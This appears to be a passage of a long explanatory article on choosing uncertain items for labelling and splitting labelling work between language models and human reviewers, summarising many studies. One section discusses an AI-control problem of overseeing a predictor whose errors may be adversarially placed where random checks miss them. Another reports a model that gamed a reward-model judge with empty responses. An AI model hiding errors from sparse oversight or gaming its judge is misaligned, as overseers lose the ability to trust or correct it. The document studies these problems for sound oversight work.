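Here is how it works with five samples, alongside the entropy score that they also tested:

| Five sampled answers | Disagreement | Entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 18, 18, 18, 18, 20 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 18, 18, 18, 20, 20 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 18, 20, 12, 36, 9 | 5/5 = 1.0 | 2.32 |

Disagreement is the same in the second and third rows. It works poorly for yes-or-no questions, which have at most two distinct answers, so many of them get the same score. For these questions, the researchers also took the frequency of each answer into account.

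The experiments used two OpenAI models from 2022 and eight sets of reasoning questions. A majority vote over 40 answers decided the final answer to each test question. The table shows average accuracy.

| Worked examples in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples from earlier work | 67.9% | 79.1% |
| New examples, random questions | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| New examples, highest disagreement | 74.9% | 80.9% |
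| New examples, highest entropy | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Choosing uncertain questions added 1.5 to 3.5 points over choosing random ones. Diao and colleagues emphasise the larger gain over the standard examples, which was 7 points for text-davinci-002 with the disagreement score. More than half of that gain, 3.9 points, could be had by writing new examples for random questions. Each prompt contains so few examples that another random draw could have given a noticeably different result.

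Stated confidence was a poor way to choose questions, probably because the model was overconfident. Questions chosen by one model were also useful to other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77.1% on GSM8K with examples made from questions it was unsure of, and 78.7% with examples made from questions Llama 2 70B was unsure of. This suggests that the method finds questions that make good examples for many models, perhaps because they are hard, rather than mainly filling gaps in one model's knowledge.

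### Preference pairs

Developers often train models on preference labels, which record the response a person prefers out of two. A reward model needs many of these labels to learn to predict people's choices. Labellers agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, so irreducible uncertainty is a serious problem here.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested active learning on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on up to 4,096 labels from a pool of 92,858. They tried selecting the pairs with the lowest confidence, the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most, and the pairs that a randomly chosen ensemble member rated highest. None of these methods did significantly better than random selection over five runs, even though the reward model's probabilities were well calibrated.

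To find out why, they trained a model on all the human labels and used its predictions to generate labels for a new ensemble. This gave them the exact probability of each label, so they could measure the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation between that error and the disagreement among the ensemble's members was at most 0.36. They suspect that the members were too similar, because all started from the same pretrained model.

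Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found another problem in the same data. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, roughly one for every seven pairs. When they selected batches of pairs by BALD, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. If the model is unsure about one pair of summaries of a post, it is likely to be unsure about the other pairs for that post too. Labelling one pair makes the others less informative, but their scores don't change until the model is retrained.

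Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that favours prompts unlike those already selected:

$$\text{score}=\hat U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,\hat H(X_{\text{train}}\cup\{x\})$$

Here *Û* is the ensemble's BALD score for prompt *x* with responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, *Ĥ* estimates how spread out the selected prompts would be if *x* were added, and *β* sets the balance between the two. The ensemble consists of small networks on top of a frozen language model, so retraining it takes little compute.

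With a 7-billion-parameter language model, BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries. BALD alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit test. With models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction was 31% to 32%. Melo and colleagues judged the reward models by the probability they gave to people's actual choices, but did not train a chatbot with them, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

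### Labels from a larger model

The supervisor can also be a larger teacher model, which labels the questions the student model is unsure of. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM on a Budget*, used this approach at the US Federal Reserve to train cheap text classifiers with labels from Gemma 3 27B. One task was to sort 125,179 public comments by the type of person or organisation that wrote them. The other was to judge whether 12,288 news headlines suggested that GDP was rising, falling or flat.

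The method draws an item at random and accepts it with a probability equal to its least-confidence score. If the student gives its preferred label a probability of 40%, the item has a 60% chance of going to the teacher, and at 95% the chance falls to 5%. This avoids scoring every item in every round, which ranking the whole pool would require. The table shows how many labels the students needed to reach 90% accuracy on the public comments, averaged over five runs.

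| Student | Uncertainty-based selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 875 | 2,075 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1,825 | more than 6,275 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2,250 | more than 6,275 |

Selection made little or no difference to the number of labels that a fourth student, a random forest, needed to reach a given accuracy on the comments. But it helped a lot on balanced accuracy, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. DistilBERT, the only language model among the students, typically needed just 10% to 20% fewer labels with selection, and that result comes from a single run. Luccioli and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT was overconfident, or that it already learned well from random examples, but they tested neither explanation.

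In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the teacher to write new questions as well as answers. In each round, they selected 1,000 questions that the student was unsure of, as measured by its average loss per token on its own answer. Ranking by this loss is equivalent to ranking by length-normalised token confidence. The teacher, usually GPT-4o, wrote a similar question for each selected one and solved it. They then retrained the student from its original state on all the teacher's examples so far.

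The experiments tested four students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on a different set of mathematics or logic problems. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best active method. That range somewhat overstates the advantage of active selection, because the best method for each dataset was chosen after the results were known. Across all four datasets, selecting questions by uncertainty alone had the best overall record. Using a language model to judge the student's answers cost much more and worked less well, and two methods that aimed for variety barely beat random selection. Choosing questions with a separate reward model did worse than random selection on a number puzzle, perhaps because the puzzle was unlike the reward model's training data.

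### Where random selection was hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online preference training. The model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better response in selected pairs, and training makes the preferred responses more likely. The model then writes new responses, so the pool of responses keeps changing. The models being trained had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and each experiment used a dataset of 10,000 examples. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Beaver and Skywork) and three sizes of GPT-5.

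They measured each student's win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the student's responses to those of the model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether the student had lost general ability. The table shows some of the 27 comparisons, most of them averages over three runs.

| Judge, task and student | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
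|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork, harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Beaver, harmlessness, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa, instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

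With the GPT-5 judges, random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons. The results with the reward models were mixed and sometimes very noisy. In the Gemma row, the standard deviation of the benchmark change for random selection was 15.9 points, probably because one run failed badly. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may protect weak models from such failures. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in six comparisons with random selection and in three with active selection, but three runs each are too few to establish a difference.

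The method they tested also selects on more than uncertainty. It first picks the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy. From these it picks the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward, where the model already has the strongest preference. The experiment therefore shows that this combination did not beat random selection, but not how well choosing the most uncertain pairs would have worked.

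Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, found that simple statistics of a model's activations, such as their mean, variance or largest value, were poor predictors of which worked examples help in a prompt. They put each of roughly 1,000 candidate examples per dataset in a prompt by itself and measured accuracy on the whole test set, mainly with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Across three sets of factual questions and one of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between these statistics and accuracy never exceeded 0.33 in absolute value.

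That is evidence against choosing examples by these statistics, but little evidence for or against uncertainty sampling, because none of the statistics measured whether the model was unsure of an answer. Osman and colleagues suggest model uncertainty as an alternative. They think the statistics may fail because models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, but they did not test this.

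### Why the results differ

**Strong pretrained models.** Oh and colleagues argue that a model with extensive pretraining needs so little guidance that randomly chosen examples are enough. This is a conjecture, since they did not vary the amount of pretraining, and other experiments give it little support. When Tamkin and colleagues compared pretrained image models with untrained ones, active learning helped only the pretrained models. The saving that Melo and colleagues found hardly changed across models of 7 to 140 billion parameters. DistilBERT's small gain fits the argument, but it could also come from poor confidence scores. None of the studies covered here trained a frontier model.

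**Redundant items** are the explanation with the best experimental support. Melo and colleagues counted the repeated prompts, added a term to avoid them and saw an improvement. The benefit of variety depends on the pool, though. The variety-seeking methods that Kessler and colleagues tried did little for mathematics and logic problems. In their setup the teacher rewrites every selected question, and they suspect this adds enough noise to cancel the benefit.

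**Unanswerable or disputed items.** Gleave and Irving conjecture that uncertainty sampling failed on summaries because the least certain pairs were often ones on which people disagree. The successes with mathematics problems fit this explanation, because those problems usually have one right answer. Goloburda and colleagues show that confidence scores don't separate disputed questions from ones the model doesn't know the answer to, but they did not train a model on the selected questions. In the earlier label-budget example, if half the apparent errors in the low-confidence group were matters of opinion, checking that group would find no more real errors than checking the medium-confidence group. A direct test would be to have two experts independently label the selected items and a random sample, then compare how often they agree on each set.

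**Selection time.** Oh and colleagues found that one cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds on a GPU with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. This difference is a strong objection to active selection when an automatic judge supplies labels almost for free. The objection is much weaker when people supply the labels, because active selection adds less than three minutes of computing per cycle, and Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes for a single comparison.

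An unreliable judge can hide a real difference between methods or create a false one. In one run, Oh and colleagues found that Gemma-2B had learned to give empty responses to all 16 prompts they checked, while its win rate with the Beaver judge rose above 70%. Win rates from the reward models are therefore weak evidence for either method. This problem is well documented, but it can't explain why random selection also won with the GPT-5 judges, unless those judges are flawed too.

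**Scores that change during training.** A question that the student finds hard in the first round may be easy by the third, so selecting questions by old scores can waste labels. Kessler and colleagues rescored the questions in every round but did not compare this with using the original scores throughout, so their gain could come from choosing uncertain questions, from rescoring them, or from both. The repeated prompts in the preference data show that scores can become outdated even within a single batch.

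### Confident errors in the pool

Uncertainty sampling rarely selects confident errors, and the results reported for these experiments don't include how many remained after the labelling budget ran out. The bird photographs show that whether errors are confident depends partly on the model. A classifier that had learned only the background would confidently call a landbird over water a waterbird, just as the classifier discussed above confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The pretrained models were unsure about such photographs instead, and Tamkin and colleagues found that their activations represented both the bird and the background much more clearly than those of untrained models. A model can detect a conflict between the bird and the background only if it recognises both.

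The random acceptance rule that Luccioli and colleagues used gives another chance to find confident errors. If there are 20,000 items at 95% confidence, about 1,000 will still go to the teacher, which is enough to expose a large cluster of mistakes unless the teacher makes the same ones. Their experiment could not have revealed shared mistakes, because it apparently measured accuracy against the teacher's labels.

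## Dividing labelling work between models and people

Often the goal is to get correct labels, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. For example, a moderation team needs correct decisions about posts, and a social scientist needs a correctly labelled set of articles. In these cases, people's time is best spent on the answers the model got wrong, if there is a way to find them.

### One human answer for 100,000 predictions

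Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an extreme version of this problem in *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*. Each day, a powerful model answers 100,000 questions by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer just one. The day goes badly unless all 100,000 predictions are acceptable. Christiano asked how to choose the one question to minimize the number of bad days.

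Christiano assumed that the model learns efficiently, so that its total loss over any sequence of training questions is at most 10 bits more than that of a good enough predictor. On a bad day, the model's expected excess loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit. A randomly chosen question therefore uses up at least 1/100,000 of a bit of those 10 bits on average, so there could be up to 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days. Christiano thought that no strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, but he would have been happy with any limit that didn't grow with the number of questions.

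The best question to ask depends on how much worse the model does than the good enough predictor, and there is no clear way to estimate that gap from the model's own output. Asking the question the model is least sure about doesn't solve this, because some of the model's uncertainty may be irreducible.

Christiano also wanted a method that works when the errors are adversarial. In his example, from *Active learning for opaque predictors*, the model gives 50% probability to the right account of the world and 50% to a rival that differs only in a few strategically chosen situations. One human answer about any of those situations would rule out the rival, but questions chosen at random would almost never involve one.

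The problem is easier if someone can list the competing hypotheses. If good hypotheses have at least a thousandth of the model's probability, asking the question on which the hypotheses disagree most limits the bad days to 1,000. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* refines this idea for a set of predictors that includes one good one. But a neural network doesn't come with such a list. According to Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, similar guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear predictors.

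### PAC labelling

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, aim for something more modest, which is to limit the share of wrong labels in one fixed dataset. The user chooses the largest acceptable share, *ε*, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, *α*. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model labels all *n* items and gives each label an uncertainty score *U*.
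2. Experts label a random sample of the whole dataset.
3. For every possible cut-off *u*, the user computes an upper confidence limit on the errors that would remain if the model's labels stood for all items up to *u*:

$$L(u)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\text{label } i \text{ is wrong and } U_i\le u\}$$

4. The user finds the lowest cut-off at which this limit exceeds *ε*. Experts label every item at or above it, and the model's labels stand for the rest.

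In the earlier label-budget example, the high-confidence group had 30 errors in 600 answers and the medium group had 90 in 300. A 5% error target allows 50 errors in the dataset of 1,000. The model could label the whole high-confidence group and about 66 items from the medium group, if that group's errors are evenly spread. Experts would label the other 334 items, and somewhat more in practice because the confidence limit has to allow for chance.

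The guarantee holds because *L* can only rise as the cut-off rises. Suppose *u*\* is the lowest cut-off at which the true error exceeds *ε*. The procedure can fail only if it chooses a cut-off above *u*\*, which requires the confidence limit at *u*\* to be too low. This happens with probability at most *α*. Since only this one cut-off matters, the procedure needs no correction for trying thousands of them. The chess threshold of Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed a correction because it limited the share of errors among the kept labels, which can rise or fall as the threshold rises.

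The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the uncertainty scores, so the guarantee holds even if they are poor, though experts then have to label more items. The guarantee also holds when the model makes confident errors. The random sample includes confident items, so if many of them are wrong, the cut-off falls and experts label more items.

Candès and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on each dataset, with *ε* and *α* both at 5%. The text labels and stated confidence came from GPT-4o, and the image labels came from an older classifier, ResNet-152. The "no information" column is 5% divided by the model's error rate. This is the saving a user would get from a score that ranks items at random if they knew the error rate exactly.

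| Dataset | Model's error rate | Expert labels saved | Saving with no information | Final error, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 20.2% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet v2 photographs | 35.3% | 39.1% | 14.2% | 4.7% |

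GPT-4o was more accurate on misinformation than ResNet-152 was on ImageNet, yet it saved less than a third as many expert labels. On misinformation and political bias, its stated confidence seems to have helped very little. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, because the real procedure also uses labels on the random sample and allows a margin for chance.

Better confidence scores increased the saving. Adjusting GPT-4o's confidence separately for five groups of news sources raised the saving on political bias from 13.7% to 16.7%. A trained router that chose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, together with a newly trained uncertainty score, raised it to 41.6%. The training requires some labelled articles, however. A fixed cut-off was much less reliable. Accepting every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% left 10.1% of the global-warming labels wrong.

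The 5% error limit applies to the whole dataset, including the items that experts labelled. For political bias, the model labelled only about 14% of the articles and the final error was 4.1%, so roughly 20% to 30% of the model's own labels were wrong. A student model trained on only those labels would be learning from a set with an error rate far above the guaranteed 5%.

### People for the doubtful cases

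PAC labelling treats the expert's label as the truth. But in many labelling jobs, people are less accurate than the model on most items, so it makes sense to use them only where they do better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by its Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate.

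The AI rater checked each sentence 50 times, each time searching the web, selecting quotations and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the level of agreement among the valid attempts. The human raters came from an online recruitment service and could also search the web. The AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62, and a majority vote of several people decided the other 280 sentences.

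| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people for low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences, so the combined result is probably slightly better than it would be on new ones.

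The study also tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work. When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people without help. Showing only the search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

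In a later round, people from the same pool had improved with practice, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. Practice may also explain part of the rise to 91.3%, because that test was open to people who had taken part before.

The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences above the confidence threshold, which nobody reviewed. These unreviewed errors made up about three-quarters of the errors left in the best combined result. Even if people had judged all 280 low-confidence sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. Raising the threshold sends people more sentences, but above about 0.74 the combination was no more accurate than the AI alone.

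### Sharing the work within a sentence or conversation

An expert can label part of an item and leave the rest to the model. Van Niekerk, Geishauser and colleagues (2025), in *A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction*, describe CAMEL, a system that requests expert labels only for the parts where the model is uncertain. In their example, a translation model writes "The" and has low confidence in the next word. The expert supplies "drunks", and the model finishes the sentence with "interrupted the event". The model then trains on the whole translation, including the words it generated.

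In German-to-English translation, CAMEL used less than 60% of the expert labels and matched a model trained on the full dataset. The "expert" was a larger translation model, so this result doesn't show how well the method works with people. On a second task, tracking what a customer wants during a conversation with a booking system, CAMEL reached 95% of full performance with 16% of the expert labels.

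The saving in expert time is probably smaller. CAMEL needed about as many complete translations with its own labels as without them, so an annotator would still have to read about as many sentences. When CAMEL used its own labels with a less well-calibrated confidence score (an ECE of 0.47 instead of 0.27), it needed many more translations, apparently because it accepted its own wrong labels on complex sentences.

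### AI judges that pass cases upward

Developers now use AI judges to compare chatbot responses on a large scale. A judge that is cheap to run can decide the easy comparisons and pass the rest to a stronger one. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), the cheap judges are ordinary programs, and a language model decides the cases where they disagree or abstain.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a guarantee on how often model judges agree with people. It sets a confidence threshold for each judge from 500 human-labelled comparisons, using an exact binomial limit on disagreement. A comparison gets no verdict if no judge's confidence reaches its threshold. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, a cascade of three older models met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, as intended. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts at 90% confidence met it in only 42%. To meet the guarantee, the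 cascade left 44% of the comparisons without a verdict, so people would have to judge those. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for a single judge and corrects for that judge's preference biases.

When GPT-4 Turbo acted as a judge, its stated confidence barely distinguished its correct judgements from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.548, where 0.5 is chance. Jung and colleagues instead gave the model examples labelled by five different people, one person at a time, and averaged its five predictions. This raised the AUROC to 0.755, perhaps because the average partly measures whether people would disagree.

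Newer judges do better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. JEV costs $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of responses, JEV passed 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On 570 pairs from two harder tasks, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6, but JEV had to pass it 74% of the pairs, which reduced the saving to a quarter.

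A stronger judge is little help with confident errors. JEV gave a probability of 1 to its verdict on 2,332 items, and about 50 of those verdicts were wrong according to the datasets. GPT-6 was right or wrong on the same items as JEV in all but two cases, so passing the items to GPT-6 would have corrected almost nothing. Some of these apparent errors are probably mistakes in the datasets. In one dataset, a human check of 26 items on which both judges had been marked wrong found that the evidence didn't support the official label for 24.

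Misleading style is a clearer weakness of JEV. When the worse response was more elaborately written, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate.

An unsure judge may also refer cases to experts that the experts disagree on. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried to separate these from cases where the judge lacks knowledge. The test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, with up to 10 of those labels available at the start. For the same number of new labels, choosing pairs by the judge's estimated lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

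### A moderation company's own figures

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Zefr, a content-moderation company. The language model can answer that a post breaks a rule, that it doesn't, that the evidence is insufficient or that the rule is unclear. A small regression predicts whether the model is right from its answer, its token probabilities and its stated confidence. Doubtful cases go to people, and unclear rules can also lead to a change in the guidelines.

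In one test, GPT-4o mini was wrong on 150 of about 900 text items. The system sent 148 items to review, and the reported F1 scores imply that 105 of these were errors. The other 45 errors, 5% of all items, would have gone unreviewed. A simpler rule based on token probabilities would have caught about 117 errors but required 331 reviews.

The paper reports that review cut the cost from $127 to $38, a saving of 70%, but its formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. If the system had sent exactly the 150 errors to review, the formula would give a negative cost, although Zefr would still have to pay for 150 reviews. The paper puts the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a missed error, so the 148 reviews cost as much as about 95 missed errors. Adding the 45 errors the system missed brings the total to the equivalent of about 140 missed errors, compared with 150 without review,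 so the actual saving is about 7%.

Review is worth much more where mistakes are expensive. If a missed error cost ten times as much as a review, the same system would save about 60%. These figures come from a test dataset, so they don't measure how many errors remain in live moderation. Results were also less consistent on a second dataset of 1,500 videos in 12 languages, where the regression was worse than token probabilities at ranking Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers (AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.75).

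### Random audits of confident answers

Unlike PAC labelling, a system that sends people only the doubtful cases needs a separate audit of the confident ones. If an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen confident answers and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit *r* on their error rate follows from

$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

About 300 checks without an error show that the error rate is probably below 1%, and about 3,000 that it is probably below 0.1%. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the pool, so 300 checks add little to the work of a company with a million labels but a lot to that of a team with a thousand. The unaided raters in the DeepMind study made about 25 ratings an hour and rated each sentence 5.5 times on average. At that pace, checking 300 sentences would take around 65 hours.

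The auditors also have to be accurate. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that on sentences above the confidence threshold, the majority vote of human raters was right about 82% of the time and the AI about 92%. If their mistakes were independent, the vote would disagree with the AI on about 23% of these sentences, and the AI would be right in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements. An audit by these raters would make the AI's error rate look about three times as high as it is, and replacing the AI's labels with theirs would add errors.

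A cheaper arrangement is to have ordinary raters check the sample and send a more reliable expert only the sentences where the raters and the AI disagree. With the same figures, the expert would see about 68 of 300 sentences. However, this would miss any error that the raters and the AI share, such as a common misconception.

Human mistakes also weaken the PAC guarantee. In the political-bias dataset, experts labelled about 86% of the articles. If 5% of their labels were wrong, more than 4% of the dataset would be mislabelled, before counting the model's errors. Van Niekerk and colleagues used a second confidence model to flag human labels that looked wrong, and found that automatic corrections improved the models they trained. But a model that is confident in a wrong answer may also flag a correct human label.

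Even with perfect auditors, random checks are a poor way to catch rare errors. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, as in Christiano's problem, 300 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 checks.
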